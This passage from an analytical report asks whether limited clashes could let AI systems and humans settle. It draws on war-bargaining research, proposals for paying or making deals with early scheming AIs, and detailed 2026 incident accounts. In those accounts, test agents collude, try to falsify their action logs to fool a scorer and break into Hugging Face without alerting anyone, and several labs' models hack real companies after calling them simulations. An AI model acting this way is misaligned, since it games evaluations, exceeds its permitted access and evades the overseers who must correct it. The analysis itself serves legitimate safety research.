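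Some lessons would last longer. If an escape attempt showed how far a system with certain test scores could get against a certain kind of security, humans could use the result to interpret the scores of later systems. In some places, defences also change more slowly than models, so a weakness one system found might still be there for the next.

### Deals with early AI systems

Some AI safety researchers accept that a lack of trust is the main obstacle to a settlement but think humans can do something about it. Redwood Research proposes deals with early schemers, which are misaligned systems that act strategically but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over.

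The power shift that prevents peace in the two-period example could make peace easier if companies keep replacing AI systems with new ones that have different goals. In the example, the same AI side grows stronger. With replacement, an early system does not gain from the growth in AI power, and it has as much reason as humans to fear a later system that takes over for its own purposes.

In Redwood Research's central example, a company donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI system's interests. The foundation could sign contracts, which the system cannot do because it is not a legal person. In return, the system would show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, and report the security flaws it knows about. The trustees would probably invest most of the money until society was stable and there were better tools for checking whether the system had kept its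 side of the deal.

Redwood Research expects deals to be most useful with a system that meets five conditions:

- it acts strategically and would otherwise keep undermining safety work
- it can learn about a deal and stick to it in other conversations
- it has little chance of taking over, or of making a successor that would do so on its behalf
- it trusts humans at least enough to doubt that the whole offer is an elaborate lie
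- it has goals that humans can satisfy fairly cheaply

An invented example shows how much trust such a deal needs. Suppose humans have a 50% chance of keeping control of the future, a later system has a 49% chance of taking it, and an early system has a 1% chance. With the early system's help, the humans' chance rises to 70%. They gain from promising it a share s of the future if 0.7(1 − s) is more than 0.5, so they can offer up to about 29%. The early system gives up its 1% chance and gets its share only if humans keep control and keep their word. If it thinks they are 50% likely to keep their word, it needs a share of about 3%. Some deal benefits both sides whenever it puts that likelihood above 5%, which is its chance of winning (0.01) divided by the improvement in the humans' chance (0.2).

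The example leaves out several barriers to a deal. An AI company has no authority to promise a share of the future, and a government that took the danger seriously might forbid it to negotiate. If progress is fast, there may be little time between systems that a company can control without offering them anything and systems too strong to be won over by a deal. The early system may not be able to help much. A more generous offer can make up for low trust, but only while the deal produces enough gains to cover it.

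Deals are easiest when both sides can complete them at once, for example when a system hands over proof of past sabotage in exchange for a payment that nobody can take back. The two-period example needs a promise not to attempt a takeover, which humans would find much harder to check. Redwood Research responds that delayed payment gives the system an interest in humans staying in control. This works only while the payment is worth more to the system than its chance of winning, so it is less effective with a system that is about to become strong.

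### Whether an AI system could believe an offer

An AI system has unusual reasons to doubt what humans tell it. Developers control its training data, can edit its memories, and routinely test it in invented situations. They also have a strong incentive to trick a system into admitting misalignment, so even an honest offer to pay for an admission would look like a possible test.

Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, makes three proposals in *Being honest with AIs*. Companies could refuse to stage fake versions of situations in which they might one day want to negotiate with AI systems, such as offers of payment for honest information. They could announce a particular string of text and never lie to a system when that string is present. And they could promise to compensate systems that are harmed by helping humans, especially if those systems were deceived. Finnveden aims to rule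 out deception in only a small set of situations, because researchers learn a great deal from testing AI systems in invented ones.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules that a company could adopt. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Under the draft, only designated administrators could use the honesty tags, the company would remove the tags from users' messages, and a compliance officer would publish a report every quarter. The draft allows false statements between the tags in two cases. They may appear in the general text that a model first learns from, so that the model can read public discussion of the policy. The company may also use them to test some models, but only after training those models not to trust the tags.

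The draft leaves important details open, including how a company could change the policy and which parts would bind it most strongly. It commits the company to keeping the weights of deployed systems so that it could compensate them later, but states only a broad intention to pay. A system that feared the ratchet effect would want a firmer promise. Still, a public policy with a record of several years would be harder to fake than an assurance in a single conversation.

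### Paying cautious AI systems

Another approach is to change what an AI system would demand. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

In its main example, the system values wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never exceeds 1. Rebellion has a 50% chance of success, so it is worth at most 0.5. The company offers to pay the system if it cooperates, and the system thinks there is a 51% chance that the company will. An offer of just under $394, which Forethought converts to a wage of about ten cents a day, is enough for the system to cooperate. If the system thought the chance of payment was 90%, about $81 would be enough.

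But the calculation depends on the system trusting that it will be paid. If it put the chance of payment at 49%, no sum would be large enough, because even a promise of unlimited wealth would be worth only 0.49 to it. Forethought accepts that its proposal fails for a system that is nearly certain of winning.

Risk aversion could still remove the reason for war in the two-period example. Humans fight because the AI side will demand 0.7 in the second period. If it would accept 0.5 or less, peace would be worth at least 1.5 to humans. A risk-averse AI side might accept far less than 0.5 if it thought humans were more than 80% likely to hand over the agreed share, since its chance of winning a later war is 0.8.

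Developers who failed to give a system the goals they intended may also fail to make it risk-averse. Forethought replies that risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately in training. A system 10,000 times less risk-averse than the one in the main example would still cooperate for about $3.94 million, which could be worth paying for very capable labour. But a failure to make the system risk-averse would be hard to notice, because a patient system might act cautiously in small gambles to earn its developers' trust.

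### What happened when researchers offered a model real money

Researchers have offered an AI a deal with real terms at least once, as Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, to see whether this would stop it from lying to them. In one version, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose if it objected. Claude accepted a deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000.

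Offering the model money had no more effect than offering it a chance to raise its objection with Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models. The result is better evidence that a model will object honestly when given a way to do so than that it will trade something it values for payment. Claude 3 Opus is an old model and had no realistic chance of taking power, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems for which rebellion is an attractive alternative.

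Transformer also reports doubts about larger deals. An agreement with one copy of a model may not bind the others. Payments for proof of past scheming could lead a system to scheme and save the evidence to sell later. And a system that reveals its hostility may lose any chance of the future it wanted, because its developers could modify it or refuse to release it.

### How a clash would change the terms

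If deals are possible, a limited clash that exposed an AI system's weakness would make the system more willing to deal and humans less willing to make concessions, and a clash that exposed its strength would do the reverse. The example of the early system illustrates the size of these effects, using invented figures for each result of the clash. In every row, the system's help would raise the humans' chance of keeping control to 70%, and the system thinks there is a 50% chance that they would keep their word.

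| What the clash shows | System's own chance of winning | Humans' chance without its help | Smallest share it accepts | Largest share humans offer | Trust needed for any deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clash | 1% | 50% | 2.9% | 29% | 5% |
| Weakness | 0.1% | 60% | 0.3% | 14% | 1% |
| Strength | 20% | 40% | 57% | 43% | 67% |

If a clash shows that the AI system is weak, the system would accept almost any offer, but humans have less to gain and may decide that a deal is not worth the trouble. The clash may also have already given them the evidence of misalignment that they would otherwise have traded for. Humans are willing to offer more after a clash that shows the system is strong, but it then wants more than they can give unless it trusts them considerably.

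A clash can also affect trust. Later systems might learn from their training data how a company treated a system it caught. If the company promised to spare the system and then deleted it, later systems would have good reason to refuse the company's offers. If the company kept the system's weights and paid what it had promised, the trust needed in the last row of the table would be easier to establish.

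Humans could limit the ratchet effect by announcing terms before any clash and keeping to them afterwards. In the table, the system would accept a standing offer of 5% both without a clash and after a clash that exposed its weakness, and humans would still gain from it. The system would then lose less by revealing its weakness. It would reject the same offer after a clash that exposed its strength, when humans would have to offer more than eleven times as much.

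## Whether fighting has taught states to settle

No clash between AI and humans is known to have led to a settlement, so the closest evidence for the learning view comes from wars between states. The Russo-Japanese War, Fearon's example of private information, seems to fit the view well, although Russia changed its mind only after more than a year of defeats. Russia was confident in 1904 but lost battle after battle. Min (2025) recounts in *Words of War* that the tsar held out until the battle of Mukden in early 1905, where the two armies together suffered over 150,000 casualties, and a naval disaster at Tsushima in May. He then agreed to talks, which opened in August and produced a treaty within a month.

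### Evidence from individual battles

In *Settling It on the Field*, Ramsay (2008) ran one of the first tests to use data on individual battles. He took 379 battles from a United States Army dataset, covering wars from 1904 to 1982, and split the larger wars into pairs of opponents, for a total of 35 pairs. For each battle he recorded whether the fighting between that pair ended after it. He used the number of days the two sides had spent in battle to measure how much they could have learned.

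If battles teach states about their chances in a long war, peace should become more likely as battle days add up. If fighting instead screens out states that were bluffing, the chance of peace should rise at first, because those states get out soon after the bluff fails. It should then fall, because the states still fighting would have fought even if they had known everything about their opponent.

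Ramsay estimated how the chance that a war would end changed with the number of battle days, letting the data determine the shape of the curve. The chance rose over the first 30 or 40 battle days and then fell over most of the range. After 250 to 300 battle days, it was lower than at the first battle. It rose steeply again only in the longest wars, probably because one side was exhausted. He concluded that screening explains the pattern better than learning about strength does.

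He also tested whether surprising battles end wars. In the most extreme cases, the chance of peace rose from about 8% to 25% after a battle whose losses departed sharply from the earlier trend, but the effect was not statistically significant. Ramsay points out that luck affects every battle, so leaders have little reason to change their minds over a single odd result. The same would apply to a single AI incident.

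The falling part of the curve is weaker evidence against learning than it looks. Suppose half of all wars have a 10% chance of ending each week, the other half have a 1% chance, and nobody learns anything. Among the wars still being fought, the average chance of peace starts at 5.5% a week and falls to about 2.2% after 20 weeks, because most of the wars that were easy to end are over. This effect could hide learning even if it were happening in every war. When Ramsay allowed for fixed differences between wars and between decades, the curve kept its shape, but the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.114).

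The dataset also leaves out naval battles and covers mostly Western powers and Israel. Its only entry for the Winter War between Finland and the Soviet Union is the battle of Suomussalmi, which Finland won. In the data, that war therefore ends after a Finnish victory, although the Soviet army broke through the main Finnish defences before the peace.

Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, reached conclusions more favourable to the learning view. He collected data on when each side's soldiers died in every war on the standard Correlates of War list. He found that settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, and that countries were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting did not promote settlement, which counts against the idea that one dramatic clash could bring AI and humans to terms.

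Weisiger also found that learning sometimes takes a change of leader, especially in autocracies. New leaders with no political ties to whoever was in power when the war began were more likely to take office when the war was going badly, and more likely to end it. A government may therefore have evidence that it should settle long before it has a leader willing to act on it.

### Recent battles and successful talks

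Min's data are the most detailed. They cover 1,708 battles and 189 periods of negotiation in 92 wars between 1823 and 2003, and record for each day whether the sides were negotiating. Min scored each battle as a win for the state that started the war, a win for its opponent, or inconclusive. He then calculated one side's lead in battles won over the previous 60 days.

Before 1945, each extra battle in this lead raised the chance that talks would begin by 15%, and the chance that talks under way would end the war by 27%. A three-battle lead would therefore raise the chance of talks by about half and double the chance that they succeeded. For wars after 1945, Min found no significant link between recent battles and the start of talks. But a one-battle lead more than doubled the chance that talks would succeed, with a wide margin of error (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.2 times).

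He attributes the difference to outside pressure. States negotiated on 11% of war days before 1945 and on 28% afterwards. An earlier article, *Talking While Fighting* (Min, 2020), linked this increase to international pressure for peace, especially from nuclear weapons and alliances, and found that talks after 1945 were a much weaker sign that a war was about to end. Across the whole period, 34% of the talks that the warring sides arranged themselves ended the war, compared with 14% of those that outsiders pressed on them.

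Some states also use talks to gain time. During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain's ships sailed for the South Atlantic while mediators carried proposals between London and Buenos Aires. In Min's data, the side that was attacked tends to do better after talks fail. A pause for talks between humans and an AI side might likewise help whichever could make better use of the delay.

One of Min's findings fits poorly with the learning models. If each side's strength is fixed, an old battle should be as informative as a new one. Yet the balance of victories over the last 60 days predicted when talks would begin or succeed, while the total balance since the start of the war did not. Leaders may have short memories, or they may believe, often correctly, that strength has changed since the early battles.

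### What the statistics cannot separate

A side that has lost several battles in a row has learned something about its weakness, but it has also lost soldiers and ground, so it may settle because the war has made it weaker. None of these studies fully separates the effect of learning from the effect of these losses. If wars end mainly because of the damage, as in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, the statistics overstate how much a failed escape could do to bring about a settlement.

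Ignorance about strength may also be a poor explanation for many wars. *Reasons for Peace*, a working paper by Ramos-Mercado that builds on Min's battle data, finds that in at least a quarter of wars one side had ten times the military capacity of the other. Ramos-Mercado doubts that Argentina was unaware that Britain was stronger. In his model, both sides know each other's strength, but there is a small chance that either is obstinate and will never compromise. A weak side can fight on as if it were obstinate, and the stronger side gradually comes to believe that it is. Pauses in the fighting also delay agreement in the model. If the model applied to a conflict with AI, fighting would teach humans more about the AI side's willingness to compromise than about its capability.

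*Logics of War* (Weisiger, 2013) gives learning a more limited role. It argues that when leaders start a war because they expect an easy victory, events usually correct them quickly and with fairly few casualties, which makes a negotiated agreement easier to reach. It attributes the rare, extremely destructive wars mainly to mistrust of the other side's intentions. These two explanations correspond to private information and commitment problems, and they suggest that learning works best on mistakes that were easy to correct anyway.

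All these results depend on how historians have classified the wars. Weisiger and Min both relied on the Correlates of War list. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* finds that more than 30% of the 95 wars on that list need a correction to at least one important entry, such as who started the war or how it ended.

### Repeated crises

Most of the AI incidents that people worry about would be much smaller than a war, and closer to the crises in which two states threaten each other and then de-escalate. If rivals learn about each other from small confrontations, two states that have been through several crises with each other should handle the next one better.

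Russell Leng, a political scientist who studied pairs of states in recurring crises, found the opposite. *When Will They Ever Learn?* (Leng, 1983) proposed that leaders judge their bargaining by how the last crisis turned out and believe success depends on showing power and resolve. *Crisis Learning Games* (Leng, 1988) found that, among evenly matched states, those that did badly in one crisis were likely to bargain more coercively in the next.

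On the learning view, a state that backs down should conclude that it is weaker than it thought and ask for less next time. The states Leng studied concluded instead that they had not been tough enough. One reason may be that a crisis without fighting is a poor test of strength. It shows which side was more willing to take risks, and a side that lost for that reason can expect to do better by taking more risks next time. This fits Fearon's remark that leaders in a crisis often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight but not of their own chance of winning.

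Leng's *Bargaining and Learning in Recurring Crises* examines three rivalries after the Second World War: the Soviet Union and the United States, Egypt and Israel, and India and Pakistan. These rivalries led to twelve major crises and seven wars in about 25 years. The lessons that leaders drew from one crisis most often led them to use tactics that made the next crisis more hostile and war more likely.

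Crises may simply recur between states that have the most to fight about, so earlier crises could be a symptom of the dispute rather than a cause of war. Colaresi and Thompson examined this question in *Hot Spots or Hot Hands?* (2002), a study of serial crises, and found that war became more likely as a pair of states went through more crises, with rivals at particular risk. Past fighting may also make later wars harder to end. Long argues in *Time Present and Time Past* that past fighting makes the people whose support leaders need more determined to win outright, so leaders can accept fewer terms.

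This evidence weakens the case for learning through many small clashes. In the earlier example, ten clashes that each had a 5% chance of turning decisive carried a combined risk of about 40%. If that chance started at 5% and rose by two percentage points with each clash, the combined risk would be about 78%.

How far this applies to AI depends on the type of clash. An AI system that refuses to shut down until its operators give way is in something like a crisis, and operators who gave way might decide to be harsher next time. An escape attempt is more like a battle, because it tests the system's skill against the defences. AI systems also may not believe, as the leaders Leng studied did, that showing resolve is what matters, although they learn from text written by people who often believe it.

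### Khalkhin Gol, 1939

In May 1939, troops from Japanese-controlled Manchuria clashed with Mongolian troops, allies of the Soviet Union, over a strip of grassland near the Khalkhin Gol river and the village of Nomonhan. Officers of Japan's army in Manchuria, the Kwantung Army, escalated the fighting, at times without permission from Tokyo. The Soviet commander, Georgy Zhukov, attacked on 20 August and within eleven days had surrounded and largely destroyed a Japanese division. His troops stopped at the border the Soviets claimed. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire in mid-September and signed a neutrality pact in April 1941.

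An earlier clash had not produced this caution. Soviet and Japanese troops fought over a hill near Lake Khasan in the summer of 1938, and the Japanese withdrew. In the spring of 1939, the Kwantung Army ordered its commanders to respond more forcefully to border violations. Leng found the same reaction in the crises he studied.

At Khalkhin Gol, Japanese planners learned that the Soviet army could supply a large force hundreds of kilometres from its nearest railway. They had assumed it could not, but Zhukov did so with thousands of trucks. The Japanese army mostly kept this lesson to itself and hid the scale of the defeat from the public. The two sides also had different information about casualties. The Soviet army suffered about 25,000, more than Japan counted for itself, but the Soviet government did not publish the true figure for decades.

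Japanese caution lasted into 1941. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union that June, Japan reinforced Manchuria but planned to attack only if the Soviet Union moved a large part of its eastern forces to Europe. The Soviet Union did not move enough of them, and Japan expanded southward instead.

Both countries also had other reasons to settle. Germany, Japan's partner against the Soviet Union, signed a pact with Moscow three days after Zhukov's attack began, which left Japan isolated. Most of the Japanese army was fighting in China. Germany's victories in Europe in 1940 left French and Dutch colonies in Southeast Asia exposed, and Japan needed their oil and other resources. The Soviet Union wanted to avoid war on two fronts. The neutrality pact came some twenty months after the battle, so the defeat was probably one of several reasons for it.

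The peace lasted only as long as it suited both sides. In August 1945, with Japan close to defeat, the Soviet Union declared war and overran Manchuria. Japan had learned from the battle how strong the Soviet army was in 1939, but that did not stop the Soviet Union from attacking once its advantage was much larger.

### The Winter War, 1939–1940

In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union asked Finland for territory near Leningrad and in the Gulf of Finland, and offered land further north in exchange. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November, expecting a quick victory. The next day, it recognised a government of Finnish communists that it had set up itself, and refused to deal with the real one in Helsinki.

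Finnish troops then held the main defensive line and destroyed several Soviet formations in the forests to the north. By the end of January 1940, the Soviet government was willing to talk to the Finnish government. According to Min, the Soviet ambassador to Sweden, Alexandra Kollontai, and the Finnish playwright Hella Wuolijoki secretly exchanged the first messages in a Stockholm hotel. In February the reorganised Soviet army broke through the Finnish line, and the two governments signed a peace treaty on 12 March.

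Both sides changed their demands. The Soviet Union gave up its communist puppet government and left Finland independent. Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory, considerably more than Moscow had asked for before the war. Soviet leaders had learned that Finns would fight hard and that few of them supported the puppet government. Finnish leaders learned in February that they could not hold out alone. This resembles the earlier example of a narrowly failed escape.

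Learning explains only part of why the two sides settled. The Soviet breakthrough also destroyed much of Finland's ability to resist, and the Finnish army was running short of men and shells. Britain and France were discussing an expedition to Finland, so Stalin risked a war with them if he kept fighting. Norway and Sweden would not let British and French troops through, which made the help less credible to the Finns.

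The settlement lasted fifteen months. Soviet pressure on Finland continued after the treaty, and in June 1941 Finland joined the German attack on the Soviet Union to recover what it had lost. German leaders had seen the Red Army's failures in December 1939 as further evidence that it was weak, although it had begun to correct them in February 1940. An observer of an AI incident could make the same mistake by judging a whole class of systems from the failure of one version.

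### Conditions the two cases shared

Neither of these confrontations was small. Khalkhin Gol caused more than 40,000 casualties, and about 150,000 soldiers died or went missing in the Winter War. Both still count as limited clashes, since both sides survived. Four conditions helped them to end in a settlement:

- **Survival.** Each government outlasted the fighting and could use what it had learned.
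- **Communication.** Japanese and Soviet diplomats negotiated in Moscow, and Finland had the secret channel through Stockholm.
- **Shared evidence.** The sides disagreed about casualties, but neither could hide the loss of a division or a broken defensive line.
- **Slow change.** The fighting lasted about four months in each case, and the population and industry behind each army changed little in that time.

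Communication is the condition most likely to hold between AI and humans. Many AI systems can already discuss terms in ordinary language, and their developers can reach them at any time. But the developers control the channel, and there is no obvious neutral go-between like Sweden. A deal also requires someone on each side who can make the others on that side comply. Tokyo struggled to control its own army in Manchuria, and a single AI company or copy of a model may have even less control over other companies or copies.

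An AI system's survival after a clash depends largely on humans. The company that catches it decides whether to keep its weights and whether to tell it or its successors what happened.

Humans and AI systems could have the same evidence after some clashes but not others. Operators usually have logs of a contained incident, but the AI system may not remember it and may depend on what humans later publish. Some break-ins may also go unnoticed, unlike Zhukov's attack, which was obvious to Japan.

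The condition that strength changes slowly is the least likely to hold. German impressions of the Red Army were out of date within months because the army had reorganised, and AI developers can replace a model in that time. Unless humans paused training while they negotiated, both sides would be relying on evidence about a system that was already being replaced.

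## What the AI incidents of 2026 revealed

AI and humans probably came closest to a limited clash in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google later confirmed that their own models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. People learned a good deal from these incidents about what AI systems can do and how loosely some companies were watching them, but much less about how a contest for control would go, because none of the systems appears to have been trying to win one.

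### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack and let three outside researchers examine its records. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. They described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The attack began during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to break in and bring back a hidden string as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, some of them for several days. It switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the agents' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The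 rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents on a shared service that supplied their software, and it asked them for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

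The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they believed the scorer would also read the record of each agent's actions and reject any answer not reached in the intended way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, partly by learning to falsify the record of their actions.

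This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were looking for data that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it got a Hugging Face server to return internal data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part. According to OpenAI, it took them under 13 hours to go from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

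At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators. The investigators could not establish why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI first found evidence on 20 July that the attack came from its own test.

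### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents they studied joined the attack mainly to get information about the scorer. They used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting this information, which was the main motive for about 60 of them, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or the records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. Early coverage had treated the attack as an attempt to steal answers. In an August interview on the radio station WUWM (2026), a reporter described the target as the company that held the answers to the test.

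Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Another refused to take part. A third held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. One agent asked the others for permission to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. The agent that had found the way into Hugging Face's servers vetoed the email as social engineering.

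No agent in the records tried to alert a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered it.

The agents also took risks for one another. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the rest, and others pressed them to go ahead. One agent that could have kept working for a long time hesitated to end its run this way, but agreed after reasoning that its own task was probably worth little by then.

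### The Claude, Meta and Google incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents on 30 July, and the company found a fourth in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covered all four. Irregular, an outside partner, had built all the tests, in which Claude's task was to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

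Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In each of its four runs, it recognised that the company was real but attacked anyway, mostly assuming that the company was a permitted target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms checking new software. One firm leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter its live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Early in the run, Claude had written that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and was not acceptable, but it then decided it must be in a simulation.

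An internal research model lost its assigned target when the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a complete replica, and broke into neighbouring systems. It stopped after coming across the name of a real company. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic had studied this incident the least.

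Anthropic changed its reading of these events between July and September. In July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, largely because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. It then showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the Mythos 5 run on its own. The copies classified 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly concluded this in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that the models were reckless. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything.

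Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, reached the internet through a setup error and changed the company's internal systems. Irregular had also worked on that test. Meta told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like other companies' models, and promised a full account. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google had confirmed similar break-ins during its own tests.

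### How well the incidents fit the learning model

The table checks whether the five incidents with the fullest public accounts meet the assumptions of the learning models: opposed aims, a contest with an uncertain outcome, a result both sides can see, and offers between them.

| Incident | What the sides disagreed about | Was the outcome in doubt? | Who discovered it | Demands or offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
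| Hugging Face attack | A test score and access to data | Yes | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | None to either company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whether a real company was a permitted target | Hardly, since basic methods worked | Anthropic in July | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | How far Claude could go to finish a task | Yes | PyPI removed the package within an hour, Anthropic in July | None |
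| Claude research model | Which systems Claude could attack | Hardly, and the model stopped by itself | Anthropic in July | None |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether Claude could drop the task | Unclear | Anthropic in August | Claude tried to abandon the task |

These disputes were small, and a deal would have been easy to find. OpenAI would have gained by learning which of its test tasks were impossible. An agent with an impossible task would have benefited from reporting it if it got credit for the report, but the agents had no reason to expect credit.

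One of Anthropic's experiments supports this interpretation. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction allowing it to end the task without penalty if it could give a valid reason why a fault had made the task impossible. When the replay began at the point where the model found its target gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When the replay began later, while the model was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. So at least one of these incidents might not have happened if the model had been free to stop, even if neither side had learned anything about the other's strength.

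False beliefs about human strength made the Hugging Face attack worse. The OpenAI agents overestimated what humans would learn from their logs and prepared for a check that nobody ran. The earlier inference from Meirowitz's work was that such a mistake might lead to an early settlement, but these agents attacked an outside company to find out more about the check. An AI system that thinks humans are watching closely may behave better, or it may try to defeat the surveillance. These agents had no settlement offer to consider, so they could only try to defeat the surveillance or fail.

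The result of the attack was also hard for either side to interpret. Some of the agents that Hugging Face locked out did not realise that anyone had acted against them. One saw an error message, decided that the service was probably overloaded, and waited for it to recover. The agents' sudden stop on 12 July left the defenders with only the remaining agents to deal with, but it gives almost no information about Hugging Face's defences, because an unrelated shutdown would have stopped strong and weak attackers alike.

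The agents made no demands of OpenAI or Hugging Face. The closest they came to negotiating was applying to the owners of restricted datasets for access, and a few of these applications succeeded.

The Meta and Google cases add little to this comparison without a fuller account of what those models were trying to do.

### What they revealed about capability

The Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence of capability. The agents found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a long chain of break-ins. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have.

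The agents could also organise themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board during its active periods, and others passed its tasks on. The agents developed rules for reserving shared resources and vetoing each other's plans, and later began to sign messages to prevent impersonation. The evidence is mixed on whether an AI side could make its members keep to a settlement. Some agents waited for permission and obeyed vetoes, but one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead.

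Other parts of the record are less impressive. The agents tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, and by 13 July they had not succeeded. They also built theories about why their machines kept restarting, but later events disproved some of these theories.

The attack is probably a lower bound on what these models could do against humans, since they were not trying to hide from people or keep a lasting foothold. But it overstates the danger from the versions that customers use. When OpenAI later gave models the instructions and software setup of its released products, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test fell by a factor of more than 100.

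The Claude incidents reveal less about capability. In the three that Anthropic reported in July, Claude got in through weak passwords, unprotected access points and other basic routes. A fairly weak system might have done the same, so these break-ins should barely change an estimate of how strong Claude is.

### What they revealed about intention

People can infer from these incidents what some AI systems were willing to do for a small reward, but it is harder to infer what the systems would do if they had a chance at power. The OpenAI agents were willing to break into a company unrelated to their task to get a passing score. Theories of early action instead describe desperate systems that attack because they expect humans to replace them.

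Anthropic could study intention more closely because it could replay its incidents. It took the record of a run up to a chosen point, edited it, and let the model continue from there many times. Replaying an incident, which states cannot do with a battle, can separate a system's usual behaviour from luck.

In the original run, the research model recognised a real company and broke off the attack, which looked reassuring. When Anthropic replayed this moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

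The replays also showed how little Claude's statements could be trusted. Hints that its surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to write that they might be, but did not significantly change what it did. It became much more cautious only when Anthropic added a line stating plainly that a server was live on the public internet. It then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read (27% against 13%). Fearon's point that words alone are poor evidence seems to apply here, though the model may have been misleading itself as well.

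One finding is a bad sign for settlements. Anthropic inserted a reminder that Claude should deal only with the systems named in its task. Mythos 5 stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. In theories of commitment problems, a side breaks a deal because it gains by doing so. A system like this might break one simply because it had become absorbed in its work.

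### What they revealed about human defences

OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the shared software service, so it took the service offline. But the incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

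OpenAI's discovery began with another break-in. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts that agents in a separate run found keys the earlier agents had left behind and used them to take over an OpenAI computing cluster. This set off an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face.

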